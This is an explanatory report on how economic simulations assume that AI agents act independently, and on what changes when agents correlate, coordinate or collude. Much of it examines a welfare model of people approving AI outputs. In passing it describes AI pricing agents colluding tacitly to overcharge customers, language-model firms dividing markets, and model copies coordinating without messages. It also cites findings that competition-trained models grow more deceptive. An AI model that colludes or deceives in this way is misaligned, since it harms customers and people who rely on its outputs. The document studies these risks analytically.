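# The assumption that AI agents act independently in economic simulations, and what changes when they coordinate

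## What it means to say that AI agents act independently

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions on behalf of a person or a firm. It might set the price of a hotel room, bid in an advertising auction or advise a manager on which supplier to use. In economics, an agent makes decisions for somebody else, the principal, while in computer science an agent is an autonomous system that performs tasks for a user (*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used commercial agents and included only systems that work with little oversight, plan towards a broad goal, act on their surroundings through software tools and handle loosely worded instructions. Economic models use a much looser definition, under which a program that only picks a price each morning counts as an agent.

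An agent-based simulation is a computer model that follows many separate decision-makers, called agents, step by step and adds up what they do. The programmer gives each simulated person or firm a starting position and a way of choosing. In each round, all the agents choose, the program works out the consequences, and the next round starts from the result. Economists use these models to study how an economy changes over time, whereas the usual mathematics would only solve for the point where it settles. Traditionally, researchers wrote each agent's rule by hand. Now they can replace the rule with a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), describe the situation to it in words and record its answer.

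Many of these simulations assume that the agents act independently. Lalmohammed (2025), in *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents*, simulated 100 people who approve or reject the work of 500 AI agents, and stated in a single sentence that the AI agents "act independently of one another". That phrase contains at least four assumptions, and an economy can satisfy some of them and violate the rest.

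### Four assumptions under one word

Two of the four come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) bases its theory on the absence of coalitions, in which each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Under this assumption, called *no communication* here, agents exchange no messages and make no deals. Nash contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players can talk and form coalitions whose terms an umpire enforces.

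Nash's paper also contains the assumption of *separate objectives*. Each agent has a payoff of its own and does what is best for itself, given what the others do. Write s for the full list of everybody's strategies and pᵢ(s) for the payoff that agent i gets from it. Then s is an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

pᵢ(s) = the maximum of pᵢ(s; rᵢ) over all strategies rᵢ open to agent i,

where (s; rᵢ) means that agent i switches to rᵢ while everybody else stays put. Nobody can do better by moving alone. In a market where sellers set prices once, this condition picks out the competitive price, the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. When economists speak of independent action they usually mean no communication and separate objectives together.

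Sellers who each choose their best strategy "given what the others do" can still keep prices high if they meet repeatedly. A strategy can then be a rule for reacting to a rival, such as keeping the price high as long as the rival does and cutting it if the rival cuts. Against a rival with that rule, keeping the price high may well be a seller's own best reply, provided it puts enough weight on future profits. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) takes it as the starting point for a model of AI pricing. So two sellers can send no messages, care only about their own profit, satisfy Nash's condition, and still overcharge their customers indefinitely. To guarantee competition, "independent" needs a narrower definition, in which each agent makes its best reply within a single round and ignores the effect on later ones.

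Two agents are *statistically independent*, whatever their motives, if knowing what one did, or got wrong, does not help predict what the other did. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), where A is any event concerning one agent and B is any event concerning the other. For a whole population to be independent, the probability of any combination of the agents' outcomes must equal the product of the individual probabilities.

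The last kind of independence is *separate learning*, in which each agent improves only from its own experience. The agents share no feedback and no weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of learning by trial and error, describes the standard algorithm, independent Q-learning. Each agent has its own neural network, which estimates how much reward each of its actions will bring, and updates it using only its own memory of past moves and rewards. The agents still affect one another's learning, because each agent's reward depends on what the others did that round. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the data in an agent's private memory therefore depend on the other agents' actions even if it never sees them.

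### A fact about pairs of agents

Statistical independence is a property of the agents' joint distribution, which lists how often each combination of choices occurs. Suppose two sellers, A and B, use AI agents that each set a high price on half of all days. We can't tell from those frequencies alone whether the agents act independently, because we also need to know how often both prices are high on the same day.

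| | Independent (ρ = 0) | Perfectly correlated (ρ = 1) | Perfectly opposed (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Only A high | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Only B high | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Both low | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Here ρ is the correlation, a measure of how strongly the two move together. For agents that price high half the time, the chance that both are high is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. In every column, A and B each price high on half the days and low on the other half. But a customer who can walk across the street to the cheaper shop finds both prices high on a quarter of days in the independent case and on half of them in the correlated case. An auditor who examined only A's agent, however thoroughly, could not tell which of these markets the customer faces. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's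 AI systems in isolation. Such testing must miss the difference between these markets, among other things.

Agents can satisfy the other assumptions and still make statistically dependent choices. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) put two learners in a game with two actions each, where both earned 10 if their actions matched and nothing if they didn't. The learners sent no messages, and each tracked only its own actions and rewards, but they soon learned to match. Over 100 trials, they settled on each of the two matching outcomes about half the time. Each learner therefore settled on the first action in about half the trials, and both settled on it together in about half, whereas both would have done so in only about a quarter if their choices had been statistically independent. Claus and Boutilier note in a footnote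 that it is justifiable to assume that agents select their actions independently, but less reasonable to assume that their choices are uncorrelated, because correlation can emerge from the learning process without any agent being aware of it.

Whether agents count as independent depends on what is held fixed. Two petrol stations both raise their prices when crude oil gets more expensive, so their prices are correlated, but once you know the price of oil, knowing one station's price may not help you predict the other's. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this point about language models that answer test questions. By a common yardstick, two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of questions. If each model is right 75% of the time, that share is 62.5%. Now suppose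 half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on each of the hard questions each model has an independent 50% chance of being right. Each model's accuracy is still 75%, and their answers are independent once the question is held fixed, yet they agree on 75% of questions.

When Jo and colleagues let questions differ in difficulty in this way, much of the apparent excess agreement among real models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. This doesn't establish that the models are independent, because if they all share a blind spot, the questions that fall in it will simply look hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that an analyst who admits enough hidden factors can describe any pattern of agreement as independence given those factors. A claim that models are independent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what that independence is conditional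 on.

### Correlation, coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination is stronger than correlation, which is only a measurement. Agents coordinate when their choices depend on one another in a way that serves a joint result, whether or not they exchange messages. The two matching learners coordinated in this sense.

Agents can also share a goal and still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, then put them on the same simulated road. Although both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the specialised training failed in 2 of 40.

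Cooperation is coordination for gains that the agents, or the people they work for, share. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, between agents that ought to be competing. The mechanics can be identical, as when the agents of two delivery firms share route plans to save fuel or share price lists to overcharge customers. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what people want from that market as well as how the agents behave.

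Economists further divide collusion into explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they only observe and respond to each other's moves. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work well for AI systems, which may communicate in ways very unlike human conversation.

Three cases show how far the assumptions and the vocabulary come apart.

| Case | No communication | Separate objectives | Statistical independence | Separate learning |
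|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model that never meet | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Two bidders who take turns winning | Fails if they made a deal | Fails within a single auction | Fails, with negative correlation | Holds |
| Two firms with one pricing vendor | Holds | Holds | Can hold | Fails |

If two hairdressers who work in different cities and have never heard of each other ask the same language model what to charge, the answers will tend to match because the same weights are processing much the same question. The match can be very close. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) asked GPT-4 whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They varied the size of the increase and the political views the model was told to adopt, and collected 100 answers for each combination. In about half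 of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, even though the researchers had left the model's randomness on.

Models from different companies can also make the same choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the firm Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. This is not coordination, because neither model's choice responds to the other's, and if the outcome suits both parties, that is luck. Agents can work together only if their decisions are linked somehow, but decisions may be linked just because they share a common cause.

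The example assumes that the two copies never meet. Suppose instead that they know about each other and face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A copy might reason that its twin will choose as it does, so if it cooperates, both will. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Some decision theorists accept the argument, but it is not the standard view of rational choice. If AI agents come to act on it, they can coordinate through the correlation between their choices, without exchanging messages.

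In the bidding example, the numbers are misleading in the opposite direction. Two contractors compete for a town's road repairs, one job a month. In odd months the first bids seriously and the second bids too high to win, and in even months they swap. Each wins half the jobs, and the town overpays every month. They never both bid seriously in the same month, which matches the right-hand column of the price table with "high" replaced by "serious". An inspector who searched only for bids that rise and fall together would clear them. The contractors may have made a deal, or they may have fallen into the pattern without communicating, by watching who won. Either way, the contractor that bids too high each month could have won the job by undercutting the other, so it isn't making its best reply within that auction.

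Something similar can happen with AI agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations from 2024 in which firms run by language models, each with a memory of past rounds, chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms divided the market by specialising, without exchanging any messages.

In a slightly artificial version of the pricing vendor example, two rival shops subscribe to the same pricing software. Each shop tells it to maximise that shop's profit, and the shops do not communicate. The vendor tunes the software to each shop's circumstances so well that, once costs and demand are held fixed, one shop's price on a given day gives no information about the other's. The shops still do not learn separately, because the software learns from both shops' sales. What happened the last time one of them cut its price shapes the advice that both receive.

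Real cases are unlikely to be this pure, since a shared model usually affects prices too. The best-known field evidence doesn't isolate the mechanism either. Studies of German petrol stations reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This result is equally consistent with a shared vendor and with two separately trained programs that learned to respond to each other's moves.

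AI agents on the market usually share weights. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025 ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

### Where modellers rely on independence, and why

In the textbook competitive market, each household and firm pursues its own objective and takes the market price as given, because it is assumed to be too small to change it. The modeller can then solve each agent's problem at that price without working out what every agent expects the others to do. This gives the model a solution that a person can write down, whereas a model without price-taking may have several solutions or none that anyone can find. The welfare theorems, which state when such markets leave no gains from trade unrealised, also depend on this assumption.

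Simulations with language models tend to use the same model to make every household's decisions. *Shachi* (2025) includes a version of EconAgent, a simulated economy in which 100 agents decide each month for 240 months how much to work and spend. All 100 run on GPT-4o-mini with its randomness set to zero. Differences in skills and wealth are almost the only reason their decisions differ. If the model misrepresents how people save, all 100 households share the error, and averaging over them won't remove it.

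In research on learning agents, the case for independence is mostly that it gives each agent less to learn and observe. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which estimate the value of their own actions, with joint-action learners, which estimate the value of every combination of all agents' actions. With two agents and two actions each, an independent learner estimates two values and a joint-action learner estimates four. With ten agents and five possible prices each, an independent learner still estimates only five values, while a joint-action learner estimates 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. A joint-action learner also has to observe what the others did, which a firm often can't. In their simple matching game, joint-action learners did only somewhat better despite the extra information. The drawback of independent learning is that each agent treats its rivals as a fixed part of its environment,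 even though their behavior changes as they learn.

The benefit of majority voting depends heavily on statistical independence. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors coincide perfectly, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third models do not improve accuracy. Fifteen independent models that are each right 70% of the time would have a majority that is right about 95% of the time.

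*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for fifteen real models. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement will reflect questions with an unusually tempting wrong option, which is the "given what" problem again. The vote fails whatever the reason for the shared mistake, so the reason doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer.

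Researchers who use language models in place of survey subjects need the answers to vary roughly as separate people's would. Horton and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in the snow-shovel experiment and report that all the experiments in their paper ran in minutes for a trivial amount of money. A survey of people would take far longer and cost far more. But 100 identical answers from one model do not narrow the margin of error as 100 people's answers would. Statisticians would put the effective sample size, here the effective number of independent agents, below 100.

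Horton and colleagues address the objection that one model yields only one "observation". They answer that prompts can make a model play many different characters, and that researchers can add variety through the randomness setting or by using several models. This is a fair reply about variety but a weaker one about independence, because the characters a model plays still share any errors in its weights. Horton and colleagues recommend simulations chiefly for piloting experiments and generating hypotheses, followed by confirmation with human subjects. A pilot can be useful despite shared errors that would ruin an estimate of public opinion.

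The last reason for assuming independence, and the one least about convenience, is that it provides a baseline. We can't say that agents have coordinated unless we know what the same agents would have done without coordinating. The baseline is the competitive price for sellers and the chance rate of agreement for test-takers. In Lalmohammed's simulation, the assumption isolates the 500 AI agents from each other, so if approvals rise, dealings among the agents cannot be the cause. The simulation would have to be changed to show how such dealings affect approvals.

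## A simulated economy in which people approve the work of AI agents

Lalmohammed's simulation is a good base case because it is small enough to examine line by line. Each economic decision by its 500 AI agents needs prior approval from one of its 100 people. The simulation tracks how many outputs people approve and how much they benefit.

### What one person gains from one output

Suppose a shop manager reads a sales forecast that an AI agent has produced. The manager's utility, or benefit, from the forecast is

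U = T·S − λR − C.

T is the manager's trust in the AI, and S, the signal strength, is the reliability of the agent's output. R is the perceived risk of using AI, which is the same for everybody, and λ is how much this particular person minds risk. C is the cost in effort and time:

C = complexity / expertise + 1 / available time.

A complicated forecast takes a beginner more effort to digest than an expert, and any forecast costs more to somebody in a hurry.

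Because the formula multiplies trust by reliability, an output with S = 1.2 is worth 0.6 to somebody with trust of 0.5 and 1.2 to somebody with trust of 1, before risk and costs. This is reasonable if people act only on advice they believe. But S is always positive, so extra trust always raises utility, even when the agent is one of the least reliable, and the model can't represent a manager who loses money by trusting a bad forecast too much.

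### Adding up welfare

Total welfare, W, has four terms:

W = ΣA·U + φ·(collaboration index) − ψ·ΣC − α·Var(U).

A is 1 if the person approves the output and 0 otherwise, so the first term adds up the utility of the approved outputs. The modeller chooses the weights φ, ψ and α.

The collaboration index measures how much more people and AI agents achieve together than apart. For each pair of a person and an AI agent, it subtracts what each would have achieved alone from the utility of their interaction, counting a negative result as zero. If the manager alone would get 0.2, the AI agent alone 0.1 and the two together 0.5, the pair adds 0.2 to the index. The formula doesn't specify how to calculate what either would achieve alone. The symbol φ appears both in the index and in front of it, and the index includes pairs whether or not the person approved anything.

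The third term, the efficiency penalty, penalizes the use of people's effort and time. It applies to rejected outputs too, which makes sense because the manager has to read a forecast before rejecting it. For approved outputs, however, effort and time count twice, since U already subtracts them.

The equity penalty grows with the variance of utility across people. If two people have utilities of 1 and 3, their total is the same as if each had 2, but the variance is 1 instead of 0, so welfare is lower by α.

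### How a person decides

Approval is partly a matter of chance. Each output gets an approval score F, and the person approves it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−F)). A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, a score of 1 gives 73% and a score of −1 gives 27%. The score is

F = ΔU − λR − C + ηT + φ·NBS + γS.

NBS stands for the Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of how two parties split a joint gain. They choose the split that maximises the product of what each gains over having no deal. Calculating it requires knowing what the AI agent gains, and Lalmohammed gives no formula for that. The paper also doesn't define ΔU, the change in utility. If ΔU is the utility of the output, the score subtracts risk and cost twice, once within ΔU and once separately.

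The score also adds bonuses for trust (ηT) and signal strength (γS), which already contribute to utility. As a result, a person can be likely to approve an output whose utility is negative.

### One time step

Lalmohammed draws the starting values at random, with every value in a range equally likely, because nobody knows the true distributions.

| Quantity | Whose | Starting range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
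| Trust (T) | Person | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | Person | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Available time | Person | 5 to 20 | 12.5 |
| Expertise | Person | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Signal strength (S) | AI agent | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Complexity | AI agent | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.15 |

At each step, the program randomly pairs people with AI agents, and each person approves or rejects the agent's output. Approval increases the person's trust and the agent's signal strength, which represents the agent learning what people want. Both increases make the next approval more likely.

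The paper does not specify how many AI agents each person sees per step. If each person sees one, a run of 150 steps contains 15,000 decisions. Each person makes 150 of them, and each AI agent comes up for approval about 30 times.

Lalmohammed calls the trust update Bayesian, meaning that people revise a belief as evidence arrives, but doesn't state the rule. One of the works cited for the update, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), is instead about how to combine people's and machines' labels for the same images.

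*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives an example of a full rule for how trust changes, fitted to 39 people supervising simulated drones. Each person has two running totals, a and b, and trust is a/(a + b). Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to b. Over many tasks, trust settles at a level that depends on how reliable the machine is. If a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50, trust settles at 78% for a machine that succeeds 90% of the time and at 48% for one that succeeds 70% of the time. The rule predicted people's reported trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

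People learn from whether the machine succeeded in Guo and Yang's rule, but in Lalmohammed's feedback loop, trust rises because the person approved the output, whether or not it was good. Lalmohammed's paper doesn't describe any event that lowers trust.

### What happens over 150 steps

Welfare and approvals rise together, steeply at first, and then level off. Lalmohammed presents the results as curves and doesn't discuss their numerical values, so readers can't tell from the text how much either one rose.

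The paper also varies one input at a time. Welfare and approvals fall sharply as the AI agents' outputs become more complex. They also fall as perceived risk rises, although growing trust offsets part of that effect. Both rise with people's expertise.

The directions of these effects follow from the formulas, in which complexity and risk enter utility and the approval score with minus signs, and expertise reduces cost. Running the simulation could have shown how large the effects are, but their size depends on φ, ψ, α, η, γ and R. The paper gives no values for any of these, so another researcher couldn't reproduce the curves from it.

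Approvals and welfare rise together, which Lalmohammed takes as a sign of how much human validation matters. This is weak evidence, because trust and signal strength drive both, so approvals and welfare would rise with them even if neither affected the other.

### One interaction at the starting averages

The paper contains no worked example, but its starting distributions are enough to construct one. Trust and signal strength average 0.75 and 1.0, and their product averages 0.75. For the cost, the average of 1/expertise is 0.69 when expertise is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and multiplying by the average complexity of 1.15 gives 0.80. The average of 1/time is 0.09. So the average cost is about 0.89, and average utility is

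0.75 − 0.89 = −0.14,

before subtracting anything for risk. If R were 0.2, average utility would fall to −0.29.

With no risk, utility ranges from −1.3 for a distrustful, hurried beginner with a complicated and unreliable AI agent to 0.75 in the best case, and roughly a third of pairs start with positive utility. But in the average interaction, approving the output lowers measured welfare (W) by 0.14, while rejecting it adds nothing, because approval (A) appears only in the first term of W.

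Whether people would still approve such an output depends on the unpublished weights. The calculation here takes ΔU to be the utility of the output and leaves out risk and the bargaining term. If η and γ are both zero, the score is −0.14 − 0.89 = −1.03, and the chance of approval is 26%. If both are 1, the score rises to 0.72 and the chance to 67%. In the second case, people would approve most outputs of this kind even though each one makes them worse off by the model's measure.

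The feedback can rescue them fairly quickly. If trust rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and signal strength from 1.0 to 1.05, their product just exceeds the average cost of 0.89. With R at 0.2, the product would have to exceed 1.04, so even with full trust, signal strength would have to be above 1.04. Early on, people therefore approve outputs that aren't worth the effort, but their approvals make later outputs worth more.

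### How much the model can support

*Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) explains that some agent-based models are toys that illustrate a concept, while others aim for realism in order to make predictions or evaluate a policy. Lalmohammed's simulation is a toy, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to forecast anything. It combines trust, effort, risk and inequality in one measure of welfare, and Lalmohammed states most of its assumptions openly.

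Toy models can still produce surprises. One of Farmer's has seven equations and just two investors, a bank and a fund. When the bank is large enough or takes enough risk, prices rise slowly and then crash in a cycle of about ten years, even without any outside shocks. That cycle is hard to guess from the two investors' rules, while the main results of Lalmohammed's model are much easier to read off its formulas.

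Data on real users gives some support to the idea that trust grows with use. According to Anthropic usage data in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Some of that difference may come from sceptics giving up early. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, because they have moved from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The simulated people can't intervene this way because they can only approve or reject.

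The evidence that approved work is beneficial is weaker. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 changes that AI agents proposed to make public software run faster or use fewer resources. The people in charge accepted 57% of the changes they had decided on. The researchers then re-ran 30 accepted changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The 30 were chosen partly because they were practical to test, so the proportions may not hold for all accepted changes, but they show that an approval rate is a poor substitute for a measure of welfare.

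Signal strength has a similar problem. It starts as the reliability of an AI agent's output, but it rises when people approve, so learning to please people and learning to be reliable are the same thing in the model. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that when language models were trained to compete for customers, voters and social media users, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric.

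Lalmohammed's AI agents have no objectives, so they have no reason to deceive anybody. They don't choose their outputs, and they never compete for a person because the program assigns people at random. In *Trust or Check?*, by contrast, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model developers who earn money whenever a user adopts their AI system. The developers choose between paying extra to make the system safe and risking a penalty for making it unsafe. Users choose whether to adopt it and how often to pay for a check.

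Suppose adoption earns a developer 4, safety costs 1 and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5. From a user who always adopts, a safe developer earns 3 per round and an unsafe one earns 3.5, so being unsafe is more profitable. A user who checks every round drops an unsafe developer after the first, which lowers the developer's average over ten rounds to 0.35. But checking costs the user something. Some users never check, and others check only occasionally once they have seen enough safe rounds, returning to checking every round if they catch the developer being unsafe. Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes, including one in which unsafe AI is widely adopted. For AI to be both safe and widely adopted, penalties must exceed the extra cost of safety, and checking must cost little enough that users do it at least occasionally.

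### Where the independence assumption enters

Lalmohammed states that AI agents act independently but gives no separate equation for this assumption. It is implicit in what the other equations leave out.

| Line of the model | What independence amounts to there |
|---|---|
| Starting values of S and complexity | Each AI agent gets its own random draw |
| Utility, U | Only one AI agent's reliability and complexity enter |
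| Approval score, F | What other AI agents recommend has no effect |
| Update of signal strength | An approval improves only the AI agent that received it |
| Collaboration index | Every pair is a person and an AI agent, never two AI agents |

If three AI agents gave the shop manager the same forecast, the model would treat this as three unrelated encounters. The manager would neither gain confidence from the agreement nor wonder whether all three had made the same mistake. The model represents only each AI agent's general reliability, not mistakes in individual outputs.

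The assumption of independence does not cover trust. T has a subscript for the person but none for the AI agent, so each person has a single level of trust that applies to all 500 agents. When the manager approves one agent's forecast, the next agent benefits too, even if the two are unrelated. One person's approvals of different agents are therefore not statistically independent, even in the base case.

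The text of the paper instead suggests a relationship that develops between one person and one AI agent, which would require a separate level of trust for each of 50,000 pairs. If each person is paired once per step, 15,000 random meetings would bring a given pair together 0.3 times on average, so hardly any relationship would have time to develop.

Evidence from software projects is consistent with both kinds of trust. Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for an agent's changes rose with its own track record in a project, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, and with the share of other AI-written changes the project had accepted before, from 33% to 84%. Trust may not fully explain these increases, because in many cases the person who accepted a change had also assigned the work to the agent.

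## What coordination would do to approvals and welfare in that simulation

Lalmohammed did not run the simulation with AI agents that depend on one another, so all simulation figures in this section are this report's own calculations from the published formulas and starting ranges. The paper leaves some values out, so the calculations assume that each of the 100 people reviews one output per step, that perceived risk (R) is 0.2, and that the approval bonuses for trust and signal strength (η and γ) are both 1. They also ignore the bargaining term. Under these assumptions, the average interaction has a utility of −0.29 and a 60% chance of approval, so people approve about 60 outputs per step.

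These figures are based on an average review. A full simulation would show somewhat smaller losses, because people are a little more likely to approve outputs that are worth more to them, but each change would be in the same direction.

The AI agents can depend on one another in four ways. They can make mistakes at the same time, learn from each other's approvals, divide the reviews among themselves, or exaggerate their quality together. Each calculation adds only one of these dependencies and keeps the rest of the model unchanged.

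### Mistakes that arrive together

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that several language models can converge on the same wrong answer because they share training data and biases. The simulation has no mistakes in individual outputs, so shared mistakes have to be added to the published model. A simple way to do this is to suppose that half of all steps are good days, when the AI agents' outputs suit people's needs, and half are bad days, with the average chance of approval still at 60%.

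The number of approvals in a step is a sum of N yes-or-no decisions. Each has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of approval, and each pair of decisions adds to the variance of the total if the two tend to go the same way. If ρ is the correlation between any two decisions, the total has a variance of

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 reviews and p = 0.6, the individual variances add up to 24. Even a correlation of 0.1 between reviews adds another 238, because there are 4,950 pairs.

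| Correlation between approvals (ρ) | Chance of approval on a good day | Chance of approval on a bad day | Average approvals per step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 45% | 60 | 16 |
| 0.39 | 91% | 29% | 60 | 31 |

When reviews are independent, people approve fewer than half of the outputs in about 2% of steps. When ρ is 0.1, that happens in about 42% of steps, even though the average approval rate is the same.

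The value 0.39 is the average correlation between the errors of nine language models, as measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Approvals would usually be less correlated than errors, because people approve some wrong outputs and reject some right ones. Suppose 70% of outputs are good, and people approve 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. The approval rate is again 60%, but a correlation of 0.39 between errors produces a correlation of only about 0.09 between approvals. The standard deviation of the approval count is then 15 instead of 31. Careless reviewing makes the count steadier, so a steady count doesn't show that the AI agents are independent.

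How long the effects of a run of bad days last depends on the rule for trust, which is unpublished. One possible rule adapts Guo and Yang's, replacing the machine's successes and failures with approvals and rejections. Each person has two running totals, which start at 6 and 4. An approval adds 1 to the first total, and a rejection adds 1 to the second. The chance of approval is the first total divided by the sum of both.

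The chance of approval rises from 60% to 7/11, or 64%, if everybody approves in the first step, and falls to 6/11, or 55%, if everybody rejects. After 100 steps, the difference between the effects of an approval and a rejection would be less than one percentage point, because the totals have grown from 10 to 110. Early outcomes therefore affect the chance much more than later ones, and nothing pulls it back towards 60%. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Each person's approval rate eventually settles at a random level, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

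When reviews are independent, some people end up trusting and others sceptical, and these differences nearly average out. The economy's approval rate settles near 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. When approvals are perfectly correlated, all 100 people have the same history. The economy's standard deviation is then the same as one person's, 15 points, and the approval rate has a 25% chance of settling below 50%.

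A bad start has lasting effects only if rejections reduce trust, which Lalmohammed's paper does not describe. If trust only rises, up to a maximum of 1, a bad start delays the gains from trust but does not change the level of trust people eventually reach.

#### The equity penalty

Welfare in the simulation includes a penalty, α·Var(U), for differences in utility between people. Shared mistakes reduce this penalty because they leave people equally badly off.

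Suppose all 100 people accept an output that is worth 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, and 60% of outputs are right. Total utility averages 10 per step whatever the correlation between mistakes, ρ, but the variance in utility across people averages 0.24·(1 − ρ). The penalty is α times this variance. If α is 10, it averages 2.4 with independent mistakes, about 1.5 when ρ is 0.39, and zero with perfectly correlated mistakes. Average welfare, before the terms for collaboration and effort, therefore rises from 7.6 to 8.5 to 10, even though perfectly correlated mistakes mean that all 100 people lose 0.5 at once in 40% of steps.

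So for any positive α, the formula's average score over many steps is higher when AI agents fail together than when they fail separately, though this doesn't hold for every step. A step in which everybody fails scores −50, which would be higher than the score of an ordinary step with 60 successes only if α were greater than 250.

Each person's utility still has a variance of 0.24, but with ρ at 0.39, 39% of that variance comes from differences between one day and the next, which the equity penalty does not measure.

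Research on public safety offers a way to treat the two kinds of variation separately. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney defined equity as a preference for balancing individual risks, defined catastrophe aversion separately, and showed that the two conflict. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that his result assumes independent risks. In one of their examples, one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has a 1/4 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 1/8. A policy then changes each person's chance to 3/8. The expected number of deaths stays at 3/4, but the chance that both die can now be anything from 0 to 3/8, depending on how the new risks are correlated.

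A planner who cares about both fair chances and avoiding disasters therefore needs a measure for each. In the simulation, one term could penalise differences in people's expected utility. Another could penalise swings in total utility from step to step, which would count shared mistakes as a loss.

Leaving the penalty aside, shared mistakes don't change average welfare here, because approving one person takes nothing from anyone else. Hiring is different, since firms compete for the same applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluations would. The size of such losses is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market with shared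 advice and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

### Learning from everybody's approvals

In the published simulation, an approval raises the signal strength of only the AI agent that received it. There are 500 AI agents and about 60 approvals per step, so the average agent receives 0.12 approvals per step, or 18 in a run of 150 steps. If all the agents shared what they learned, each would benefit from all 60 approvals in every step, so a single step would give it more than three times the experience it now gets in the whole run.

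Few lessons carry over perfectly from one job to another, but sharing them has a large effect even if most of each lesson is lost. Suppose an approval raises the signal strength of the agent that earned it by 0.005 and that of each of the other 499 agents by 1% of that amount. Average signal strength then rises six times as fast, and approvals rise faster too. The average goes from 1.00 to 1.05 in about 14 steps, compared with about 83 when agents learn separately.

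Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose an AI agent produces a sales forecast that leaves out returned goods without saying so, and the shop manager approves it because the figures look good. If the agents learn separately, only that one agent in 500 picks up the habit, and it will appear in an average of 0.2 of the 100 reviews in the next step. If they share the lesson fully, it can appear in all 100. Shared learning also makes mistakes more correlated, which brings back the swings in approvals.

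Good corrections would spread as quickly as faulty habits. But the published simulation has no corrections, so a faulty habit that people approve counts as an improvement in reliability for the rest of the run.

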